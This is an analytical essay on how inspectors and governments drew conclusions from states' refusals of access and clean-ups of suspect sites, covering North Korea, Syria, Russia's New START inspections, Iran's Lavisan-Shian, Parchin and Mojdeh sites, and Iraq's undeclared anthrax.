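North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in 1990, in a single operation at an unfinished plant in Nyongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Agency inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the process.

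Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, leaves radioactive waste. The isotopes in both the plutonium and the waste depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should match, but North Korea's did not. Hans Blix, the Agency's director general, compared them to two mismatched gloves in a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. The waste implied that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and the declared plutonium implied that it had waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested several reprocessing operations instead of one. The Agency could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

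The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992, North Korea let Agency officials briefly visit two places at Nyongbyon. The officials decided that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the Agency lost interest in it. At the other they saw a one-storey building that contained military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed that North Korea was burying a nearby site laid out like a waste store. It had removed the road and planted trees and shrubs.

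The Agency first asked informally to revisit the building and to see the buried location. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, which the agreement allows when the Agency considers a state's information inadequate. It had never before requested one at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and that the Agency was relying on third-party information.

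The second objection deserves an answer, because a rival government could use inspectors to look into military bases by giving them suspicious pictures. But the Agency's own samples had raised doubts first, and the pictures were independent evidence for the same suspicion, that waste was hidden. The claim of military secrecy was weaker. The Agency said it only wanted to know what was beneath the building's floor, and it offered to discuss ways to protect secrets as long as it could take samples. North Korea also knew from the September visits that inspectors would stop pursuing a site once they were satisfied it was harmless.

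In March North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise as a further reason to keep inspectors out and then announced that it was leaving the NPT. Withdrawal required three months' notice, so its safeguards agreement was still in force when the Board met. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its agreement. The Board also found, under the North Korean version of paragraph 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

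The first finding concerned North Korea's conduct. Blix had reported that it was breaking its general duty to cooperate, along with specific articles on access and special inspections. The second concerned what the Agency knew. Neither was a finding that North Korea had hidden plutonium, although Blix told the Security Council, on the basis of the samples, that the evidence pointed that way. The refusal made that conclusion more likely, but it mainly stopped the Agency from finding out how much plutonium there was. The quantity mattered most for judging the danger, because a few grams could come from a laboratory experiment, whereas a bomb takes kilograms.

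The Board's caution has held up well, partly because its wording was hard to disprove. Years later, the Agency still could not verify North Korea's first declaration, according to a safeguards statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test did not settle whether that declaration was accurate, because by then the country had expelled the inspectors and reprocessed a much larger stock of fuel.

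The refusal also damaged the special inspection as a tool. Fisher and Mayhew write that the procedure has become "profoundly politicised" and that the Agency has not invoked it since 1993. Later refusals are harder to interpret because a state that turns down an informal request can say it had no duty to agree, and the Agency has not been willing to remove that excuse by making a formal request.

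### The bombed building at Dair Alzour

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in Syria's Dair Alzour province. Israel made no official comment at the time. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, leaks from American and Israeli officials suggested that the building was a reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that it was an empty building "related to the military" and still under construction, according to Al-Bab (2026). Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

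This was sanitization, the demolition, clearing or cleaning of a site in a way that removes traces inspectors could find. As evidence, it has two weaknesses. Israel had already destroyed the building, so Syria was not responsible for all of the loss. Syria also began clearing the site before the Agency had asked to see anything, and any government might remove the rubble of a bombed building. The argument for an adverse inference is that a state that had lost an ordinary military building to a foreign air raid could have embarrassed its attacker by showing the wreckage to journalists or inspectors. Syria did not do this, although the raid had left few secrets in the building to protect.

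American officials publicly accused Syria in April 2008, and two months later Syria let inspectors visit the site once. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The Agency thought this unlikely, and munitions that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, not natural. Syria did not allow a return visit, and it also kept inspectors away from three other locations that the Agency believed were linked to the site. These refusals were better evidence than the clearance of the site, because by then Syria knew exactly what the Agency wanted to check and why.

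In May 2011 the Agency reported that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The finding went further than the one on North Korea. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), it rested on both the undeclared construction and Syria's failure to provide information. Fisher and Mayhew write that in all six cases the Board has reported, it determined that the Agency could not verify the absence of diversion. That describes the Syrian decision poorly, because the decision rested mainly on Syria's probable construction of an undeclared reactor.

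The Board thus treated "very likely" as sufficient for a formal finding. Carlson considers the balance of probabilities the usual standard in international fact-finding, and "very likely" meets it comfortably. It would not have met the test of fully conclusive evidence that the ICJ applied in the Bosnian case, but failing to declare a reactor is a much less serious charge than genocide. The abstentions suggest that many governments were uneasy, though some probably had political reasons too.

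The Agency could test its conclusion only after Assad fell in December 2024. It had taken samples that year at the three related locations. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that the Agency found processed uranium particles at one of them, some consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide. In a letter of 17 July 2026, the new government told the Agency about a further site that Syria had never declared. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that inspectors went there in August and verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. Meanwhile, excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs.

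The Agency also worked out what the three related locations were for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), Syria had used one for converting uranium or making fuel. It had stored construction materials at the other two and planned to use one of them for reprocessing as well. Syria therefore had something to hide at all three, although samples from a store of building materials might have revealed little even in 2008.

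The Agency's wording remained careful in its 2026 report, which still called the building "very likely" a reactor, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026). But the same report listed a reactor among what Assad's government had failed to declare, and Farrey, a British diplomat, told the Board that "we now know" Assad built one (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). It is hard to think of another use for 55 tonnes of uranium metal fuel rods, so the 2011 conclusion was correct. On 9 September 2026, the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

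There is also new evidence about the clearance. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the Agency's current director general, said it was "very possible" that the Syrian authorities had set off their own explosions to hinder an investigation. If so, they did much more than remove rubble. The cooling equipment still survived underground, as did the fuel at another site.

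This is one of the few cases in which outsiders have been able to check a conclusion about a site that a state had cleared and closed. It supports the Agency's reasoning about Syria, but it does not show that states that refuse access are usually guilty. The Agency also had photographs, uranium particles and an implausible explanation, and it would have had good grounds for suspicion even if Syria had said nothing. The inference did not establish details such as the location of the fuel, which the Agency learned because a new government disclosed it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the report left gaps about the project's full scope and North Korea's role, and Grossi said he had no current mandate to investigate the North Korean connection.

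A change of government had earlier exposed secret nuclear work in Romania. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the new authorities themselves asked for a special inspection in 1992 because they suspected that his government had reprocessed a small amount of plutonium. The Board reported that case to the Security Council only for information. In both Romania and Syria, the new governments had little reason to protect the people who had concealed the work, and cooperating brought them credit abroad. Inspectors cannot count on a change of government, and Syria's came more than 13 years after the Board's finding.

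### Russia's closed missile bases

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it hard for its inspectors to reach American bases. Russia then postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission for settling such problems.

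In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia to be in compliance with the treaty. It found that Russia had breached the treaty in two ways, by refusing to facilitate inspections and by failing to hold the commission's meeting on time. The department also could not determine that Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit throughout 2022. It called this a serious concern but explicitly not a finding of non-compliance, and judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year.

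The concern arose partly because Russia, in its last exchange of data, for September 2022, had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Analysts can count missile silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty let inspectors look. Without inspections, nobody could have ruled out a small excess. A large excess was less likely to go unnoticed, because American intelligence could watch for unusual activity at the bases.

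The refusal was weak evidence that Russia had exceeded the limit. It came six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Russia had obvious political reasons to keep American officers away from its missile bases. A compliant Russia would probably have refused too, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. There were also no mismatched samples or hidden buildings to raise the starting probability. The State Department was therefore right to treat the refusal as a breach without concluding that Russia had exceeded the limit.

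If the department had applied the test in paragraph 19, it could also have reported Russia on the warhead limit, because it could not verify that Russia had complied. That would have put Russia in the same category as North Korea, although the evidence against North Korea was far stronger. A finding based only on what inspectors cannot verify is almost never wrong, but readers cannot tell from it whether a violation is probable or merely possible. The Agency's "very likely" about Syria was more informative, but the Agency risked a public mistake by saying it. A procedural finding like the American one carries little of that risk if it separates the refusal from the limit, as the State Department did, and says how likely a violation of the limit is.

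The three findings also differed in what the accused state could do about them. North Korea could have ended its non-compliance by opening two sites and handing over records, as the Board's resolution stated. Syria had to account for a reactor, which Assad could hardly do without admitting that he had lied. Russia needed only to let inspectors return and hold the overdue meeting. Instead, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, while promising to respect its limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own warhead data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. These measures matched Russia's breach, but they left each side knowing less about the other's forces. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

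## Iran's demolition of Lavisan-Shian and clean-up at Parchin

Iran razed its Lavisan-Shian research site in Tehran in peacetime, whereas Syria cleared the ruins of a building that Israel had bombed. Iran did this before inspectors had asked to see the site, but it later altered part of the Parchin military complex after they had asked to go there. The IAEA suspected that both sites had housed work on nuclear weapons, but it did not treat either clean-up as proof. It based its eventual conclusions about the sites mainly on other evidence.

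### Lavisan-Shian, 2003 to 2022

Lavisan-Shian belonged to Iran's defence ministry. A Physics Research Centre opened there in 1989, and Iran later said its purpose was to prepare for casualties from nuclear attacks and accidents. The purchase of two whole body counters, machines that measure radioactivity inside a person, made some outsiders suspicious (Lewis 2012, *Say “Landscape Architect” in Farsi*). Satellite photographs taken between August 2003 and May 2004 showed that Iran had razed the site, according to Gulf News, and Washington accused Iran of removing topsoil too.

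The Agency asked for access in June 2004, and its inspectors arrived on the 28th. Iran said it had razed the buildings because it had to return the land to the city of Tehran after a dispute between the city and the ministry, and it supplied supporting documents. It let the inspectors sample soil, plants and both whole body counters but withheld a list of the centre's equipment on security grounds.

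The soil and plant samples contained no trace of nuclear material. In its November report, the IAEA (2004) warned that the razing made such traces "very difficult" to detect in soil. With the buildings gone, the agency said it was "not in a position to verify the nature of activities" there. It drew no conclusion about why Iran had razed the site.

This caution was reasonable in 2004. Iran may well have handed the land over to the city as it said, since the site did become a public park. A genuine handover could still have been a chance to destroy evidence, and the timing looked bad. In October 2003 Iran had promised full transparency after what the Agency called "extensive concealment", and by the following May the site was bare. But nobody had yet asked to inspect it, so Iran had not defied a request. Its quick consent to the visit was equally weak evidence of innocence, because so little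 was left to find.

According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the investigation revived after 2018, when Israel stole documents on Iran's past weapons work and shared this "atomic archive" with the Agency. In 2019 the Agency had indications that someone in Iran had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003. It sent Iran questions and photographs but got no reply. Further analysis pointed to Lavisan-Shian as the location of this work. The Agency saw "no verification value" in returning because Iran had levelled the site so thoroughly.

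Inspectors looked for the uranium metal disc in September 2020 and November 2021 at a declared laboratory that had produced similar ones. They could not identify it, but Iran might have melted and recast it. The IAEA still reached a firm conclusion in early 2022. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) states that "at least one natural uranium metal disc" was drilled at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make flakes, which were then chemically processed at least twice. The disc was one of ten that together weighed about 10 kilograms. Iran had not declared the work or the material, although its safeguards agreement required it to.

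If this is right, Iran misled the Agency in August 2004 when it wrote that no declarable nuclear material had been present at the site. The clean samples from that summer were also misleading, and the razing helped delay the finding by almost 18 years. But the Agency based the finding on other information it had gathered, not on the razing.

The Agency then told Iran that it had no more questions about Lavisan-Shian and that the issue was "no longer outstanding". Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, note that the Agency does not consider this the same as "resolved". They report that the Agency now also believes Iran used the uranium in neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb.

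Iran Watch's *Explanatory Note* reproduces a note in which Iran calls the story of the disc "false and fabricated". Iran says it made uranium metal only at the declared laboratory, where the Agency has monitored the material since 2003. This is a partial answer at best, because the monitoring cannot show what left the laboratory before then.

### Parchin, 2012 to 2015

The suspicion at Parchin was about a large piece of test equipment rather than uranium. Information from member states, including satellite pictures, indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and put up a building around it, and that the building was in use until late 2003. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber that can contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Weapons designers can use such a chamber to test whether explosives compress a dummy bomb core evenly.

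The Agency published its concerns in November 2011 and first asked to visit this part of Parchin in February 2012. Satellite pictures then showed Iran covering the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five structures nearby and scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area. The IAEA (2015) lists reports of further changes up to August 2015.

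The Agency gained access only in September 2015, under a "road-map" it had signed with Iran that July, the day Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers. Yukiya Amano, then the Agency's director general, entered the main building with his deputy on 20 September. They found no chamber but saw signs of recent refurbishment, an unusual floor and an incomplete ventilation system. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

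The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that the Agency's information "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building". Samples from the site contained none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long-term storage should have left, and new satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder was there in the summer of 2000.

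The samples also contained two particles that "appear to be chemically man-modified particles of natural uranium". In a footnote, the Agency said this small number was "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material". The result is hard to interpret because a thorough clean-up could have removed many more particles. It could also have removed traces of stored chemicals, which slightly weakens the case against Iran's explanation.

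The Agency concluded from the alterations at Parchin only that they had "seriously undermined the Agency's ability to conduct effective verification". It did not conclude that Iran had tested bomb components there.

The evidence at Parchin would have supported a somewhat stronger inference than at Lavisan-Shian. Iran controlled the site, knew which part the Agency wanted to see and altered it after the request. Military secrecy could explain removing a machine or covering a building, but it is a less convincing reason to scrape the soil. Still, the most that could have been inferred is that Iran probably wanted to remove traces of something. The evidence could not have established what Iran had tested or whether the tests involved uranium.

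### Why the Board closed the file

In its 2015 assessment, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device". The work was coordinated until the end of 2003, and some of it continued afterwards, but it did not get beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material in connection with it.

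Most of this came from documents and from information that member states supplied. Iran confirmed much of what the Agency had learned about the organisations involved, but denied that they formed a weapons programme. The Agency compared member states' information on computer modelling of a nuclear device with published papers by Iranian scientists, and noticed matching passages and similar measurements.

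Procurement records provided less evidence. The Agency had indications that Iran had tried to buy relevant equipment, but none dated from after 2007. Iran admitted enquiring about a high-speed camera, but said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it had never bought one. It denied that a company had tried to buy high-speed switches. The Agency drew no separate conclusion from this evidence.

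On 15 December 2015 the Board voted unanimously to close its investigation of past weapons work, because the nuclear deal could not take effect until it did. Iran had also completed every step in the road-map, although The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* noted that Iran had left a quarter of the Agency's 12 specific questions or requests for documents unanswered. The Board accepted an incomplete account of work that had mostly ended 12 years earlier in exchange for a deal that limited what Iran could do next, but it did not declare Iran innocent.

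The archive later cast doubt on one part of that account. In 2011 inspectors had noticed that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from a laboratory's records. The Agency decided in 2014 that the gap was within the margin of measurement error. Member states had also reported that the weapons programme had kilograms of uranium metal available but had not used them. The 2022 finding about the drilled disc contradicts the claim that the metal was not used. The new investigation also led inspectors to three more undeclared sites, where they found processed uranium. The Agency has not said publicly which parts of its case came from the archive.

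### Iran's objections

Iran has a reasonable claim to military secrecy at a complex like Parchin. In 2015 it also refused to discuss some computer modelling of explosives because the work concerned conventional weapons, and the Agency accepted that such modelling has conventional uses. But Iran eventually allowed sampling at Parchin under a special arrangement, which suggests it could have protected its secrets in 2012 too.

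Iran argues that it often had no legal duty to let inspectors in. The visit to Lavisan-Shian in 2004 was voluntary, and the Agency had asked for it "in the interest of transparency". Inspectors' broader rights to visit undeclared places come from an additional protocol to the basic safeguards agreement, and Iran was not applying that protocol in 2012. But the objection is weak for Parchin, because the Security Council had reaffirmed in June 2010 that Iran must give the Agency access without delay to all the sites it requested. Iran was applying the protocol again when the Agency asked to visit the newer sites in 2019 and 2020, but it maintains that the Agency gave too little reason for its requests.

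Iran also argues that Israel forged much of the evidence. The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) objects that the Agency relied on a state that sabotages Iranian facilities and kills Iranian scientists. The Agency should be wary of such a source, and it has checked some of the material. Iran said that photographs of bunkers at Marivan, one of the newer sites, were fabricated, but they matched satellite pictures and what inspectors saw there.

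Iran has also complained that information from inspections may reach its enemies. One Iranian statement, on the Iran Watch website, described the Agency as a "cross-checking tool" for an espionage agency. Fear of leaks is a good reason for an innocent state to limit access, but it does not explain scraping soil or demolishing buildings. Albright and colleagues report that the Agency also obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired the Agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

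Finally, Iran claims that the Agency closed the Lavisan-Shian issue in 2004, but in the report Iran cites, the Agency said it could not verify what had happened there. Iran has a better argument in the Board's 2015 resolution, which "closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* replies that the later investigation concerned Iran's duty to account for nuclear material, not its past weapons work. That seems right, because closing the inquiry into that work did not release Iran from declaring its uranium.

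### Turquzabad and the finding of June 2025

Satellite pictures showed items leaving Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran, in the summer of 2018. That September, allegations emerged that Iran had stored nuclear material and equipment there, and from early November the pictures showed scraping and landscaping. In January 2019 the Agency asked Iran about the site, and Iran replied that it had held no undeclared material. Samples that inspectors took in February still contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found particles with an altered mix of isotopes, including low-enriched uranium.

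Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial storage area and said that a tenant had made minor changes to the land before returning it to the landlord. It suggested that saboteurs had planted the uranium. By 2022 it had offered no evidence of this, though in 2025 it said its security services had found new clues. The Agency concluded that some containers had been removed intact in 2018, and it did not know where they went.

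The Agency traced some of the containers to Varamin, which it believes was a small undeclared plant for processing uranium until 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings there in 2004, yet inspectors still found uranium particles in 2020. Demolition at Marivan began in July 2019, immediately after the Agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Iran first said a private buyer had pulled the buildings down for their metal, and later blamed scavengers. The timing of the Marivan demolition is more revealing than that at Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had just learned that samples from a cleared site could still contain uranium. But the Agency later accepted as "possible" Iran's explanation that a foreign-run mine had contaminated Marivan.

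The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the Board asked for a full assessment in November 2024. Grossi presented the results in June 2025. His *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* said that Iran had repeatedly failed to give credible answers and had tried to sanitize the sites, which had "impeded Agency verification activities". The Agency concluded that the sites had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme carried out by Iran until the early 2000s". It could not determine whether the related nuclear material was still outside its control, but it had no credible indications that such a programme still existed.

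Later that month the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The case resembled North Korea's more than Syria's in that the Agency did not know where the missing material was and could not give the assurance that paragraph 19 requires. But the Agency also had uranium from three undeclared sites and a detailed account of what Iran had done there. The clean-ups were evidence of poor cooperation, but the Board did not need to infer from them what Iran had removed.

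### Clearing the ruins at Mojdeh

Israel attacked Iran in the same month, and the United States joined the attack. Israeli aircraft twice hit the Mojdeh site in Tehran, which the 2015 assessment had linked to an organisation founded by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the alleged head of the earlier weapons work. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site* describes satellite images taken after the strikes. Debris covered the site on 20 June, and Iran had begun clearing it by 3 July. By 19 August Iran had razed and cleared the Institute of Applied Physics, its workshop and a building that analysts connect to another weapons group. The research group thinks Iran was probably trying to remove evidence of nuclear weapons work.

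That is possible, but clearing bombed ruins is weak evidence of concealment, as it was at Dair Alzour in Syria. These ruins also stood next to a university in the capital, so Iran had an ordinary reason to clear them quickly. Suppose a government with something to hide would clear such buildings within two months 90% of the time, and a government with nothing to hide would do so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 40% probability that the government was hiding something to only 50%.

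Clearing the site would be stronger evidence of guilt if it followed a request to leave the ruins alone. If only 15% of innocent governments would ignore such a request, and 90% of guilty ones would still clear the site, the likelihood ratio would be 6 and the same suspicion would rise to 80%. It would also help to know whether Iran removed soil and foundations or only rubble, and whether it kept the debris where inspectors could sample it.

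The order of the work provides a little more evidence. By 19 August Iran had not started clearing a damaged security building or a destroyed warehouse at the same site. It may have cleared the most sensitive buildings first, but with so few buildings the order could easily reflect safety or convenience. Iran's record at Lavisan-Shian and Parchin is a better reason for suspicion because it raises the starting probability that a clean-up is concealment, although it cannot show what was inside these buildings.

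### Access in late 2026

The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities in the months after the war. They have not returned to the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) mentions only one recent inspection, at the Bushehr power plant in September. The Agency has not been able to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. It estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

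Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but that talks cannot proceed while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Its ambassador said blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The Agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", as Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) reported. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

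The refusal is a serious breach but weak evidence that Iran is building a bomb. A government that only wanted to protect its remaining uranium would also hesitate to reveal its location, since one of the countries pressing for inspections has bombed Iran's sites. The Agency knows roughly how much uranium Iran had, but it cannot presume that Iran diverted whatever is unaccounted for, because some of it may be under the rubble of the bombed sites.

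The security excuse is less persuasive for steps that would reveal no new targets, such as a visit to a bombed site whose location is already known. The Agency has urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. If Iran refused such a visit even after the threats had stopped, it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation.

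## Iraq's unrecorded destruction of its weapons

Before the American-led invasion of March 2003, Iraq met most of the conditions for an adverse inference. It had a duty to account for its banned weapons, it controlled the evidence, and it had repeatedly lied to inspectors, who had asked it specific questions for years. The American government and several others concluded that Iraq was still hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, searchers found only munitions left over from before 1991.

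### Secret destruction in 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April, which required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. Economic sanctions would stay until Iraq disarmed. Iraq decided to declare only part of what it had. Of its 75 missile warheads for chemical or biological agents, it declared 30, all of them chemical, and it denied having a biological weapons programme.

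The plan soon went wrong, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* (2004), part of the final report of the CIA-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion. Iraqi officials had expected inspections to last a couple of months. In late June 1991, guards fired warning shots over the heads of nuclear inspectors, who still came away with photographs of hidden uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq's leaders feared another war. Mahmud Bilal, a scientist in the chemical weapons programme, recalled an order to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. He said this was impossible, but his teams completed most of the destruction that summer.

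Iraq left few records of the destruction. Nobody had written down how many warheads contained each biological agent. The destruction also broke Resolution 687, which required international supervision, although it achieved much of the resolution's purpose.

Iraq then hid that the biological weapons had ever existed. It converted Al Hakam, its main production plant, to make pesticide and animal feed. By early 1995 the inspectors had overwhelming evidence of a weapons programme, and in July Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. The following month Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents in weapons, and handed over boxes of documents from Kamil's chicken farm. These disclosures were more truthful than the earlier ones, but they made Iraq less believable because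 they showed how much it had concealed.

### The missing anthrax

Iraq declared that it had made about 8,300 litres of anthrax. It said it had destroyed this anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991, except for what was in weapons. Inspectors confirmed that anthrax had been dumped there but could not tell how much. They also found signs that Iraq had made about 6,800 litres more than it declared, as The Washington Times (2005) reported. Some of the nutrient used to grow the bacteria was missing, and there were traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq had not declared any anthrax production.

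*Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, a working document of 6 March 2003 from the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, explains why the inspectors doubted that Iraq had destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam in July 1991. Iraq said it had moved dangerous materials out of its weapons plants before the bombing began that January, so it had probably moved the anthrax too. Other information suggested that about 10,000 litres had been stored away from Al Hakam. By June, Iraq was cleaning the plant and could expect inspectors at any time, so it was unlikely to have brought anthrax back there in July. The inspectors concluded that the declared destruction had probably not happened. Their "strong presumption" was that about 10,000 litres "was not destroyed and may still exist".

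Much of this reasoning was sound. A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that the missing nutrient had gone into undeclared anthrax. Rihab Taha, who led the work on bacteria, said her staff took some of the anthrax from Al Hakam in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. They never took it back, but later deactivated it with chemicals and poured it away nearby. The inspectors had good reason to reject Iraq's account of where the anthrax went, but that did not show that Iraq still had it.

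The Iraq Survey Group could not fully account for the anthrax either. Its annex *Bulk BW Agents* described the chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003 as "very small", but found no proof that all of it was gone.

Taha's staff had dumped the anthrax within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces, on land surrounded by barracks of his Special Republican Guard. The Iraq Survey Group reported that they were "too scared to tell the Regime". They also thought changing the story would complicate matters with the UN without making the quantities add up. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, cited the anthrax discrepancy when he argued for war at the Security Council, and said "This is evidence, not conjecture" (Fox News, 2015).

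An adverse inference treats a state as a single party that knows what happened and chooses to stay silent. In Iraq, some of the people who knew hid what had happened from their own government. The Iraq Survey Group could not establish how far up the hierarchy the knowledge went, so some of the officials who gave inspectors the false account may have believed it.

### Resolution 1441 and "unaccounted for"

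In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a last chance to comply and demanded a complete declaration of its weapons programmes within 30 days. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to cooperate fully "shall constitute a further material breach", which the Council would then assess. The word "and" could mean that a breach required both. On 7 December, the day Iraq submitted its declaration, the US Justice Department advised the vice president's counsel in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) that false statements or omissions were enough by themselves.

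Like Article 38 of the European Convention, paragraph 4 made obstruction a breach regardless of what the missing evidence might have shown. Iraq's accusers were right that it was in breach. A later British and American draft resolution, published by CBS News, said the declaration contained false statements and omissions, and the Iraq Survey Group agreed that Iraq had misreported its anthrax until the invasion. But a false declaration could not show that Iraq still had weapons.

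Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean dispute and now led UNMOVIC, distinguished between weapons that were unaccounted for and weapons known to exist. In his *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003) on 14 February, he reported that more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites had found a few empty chemical munitions but no weapons of mass destruction. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not exclude the possibility. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that in June, after the invasion, he again told the Council it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" because it was unaccounted for.

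Blix still expected Iraq to hand over any weapons or provide credible evidence that they were gone. Such evidence was easier to provide for metal than for liquids. By March 2003 inspectors had accounted for 128 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had blown up, mostly by digging up the fragments. But Blix's experts doubted that anyone could measure anthrax or chemicals poured into the ground years earlier. Witnesses seemed more likely to help, and on 12 February, five weeks before the invasion, Iraq supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. Blix called the list useful and hoped for a similar one on biological weapons.

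### Why Iraq stayed ambiguous

In 2005 the presidential WMD Commission, chaired by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, reported on why American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, summarises the Iraq Survey Group's account of Saddam's motives. He wanted sanctions lifted, so he had to show that he had disarmed. But he also feared Iran and felt a "perceived requirement to bluff about WMD capabilities". A thorough inspection would have exposed Iraq's weakness, so Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing incriminating to hide. Game theorists have modelled this kind of deliberate ambiguity.

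Bluffing to make Iran think Iraq still had its weapons is only part of the explanation. Iraq repeatedly told the world that it had destroyed them, so any bluff was in its behaviour rather than its statements. Saddam also hoped to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended, which gave Iraq reasons to protect its documents and expertise. Bluffing also does not explain Taha's silence about the anthrax.

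The secrecy misled Iraqis too. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam had decided to halt the programmes. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Some still believed in March 2003 that he was keeping chemical weapons in reserve, so even a well-placed spy in the army might have confirmed the mistaken belief that Iraq still had them.

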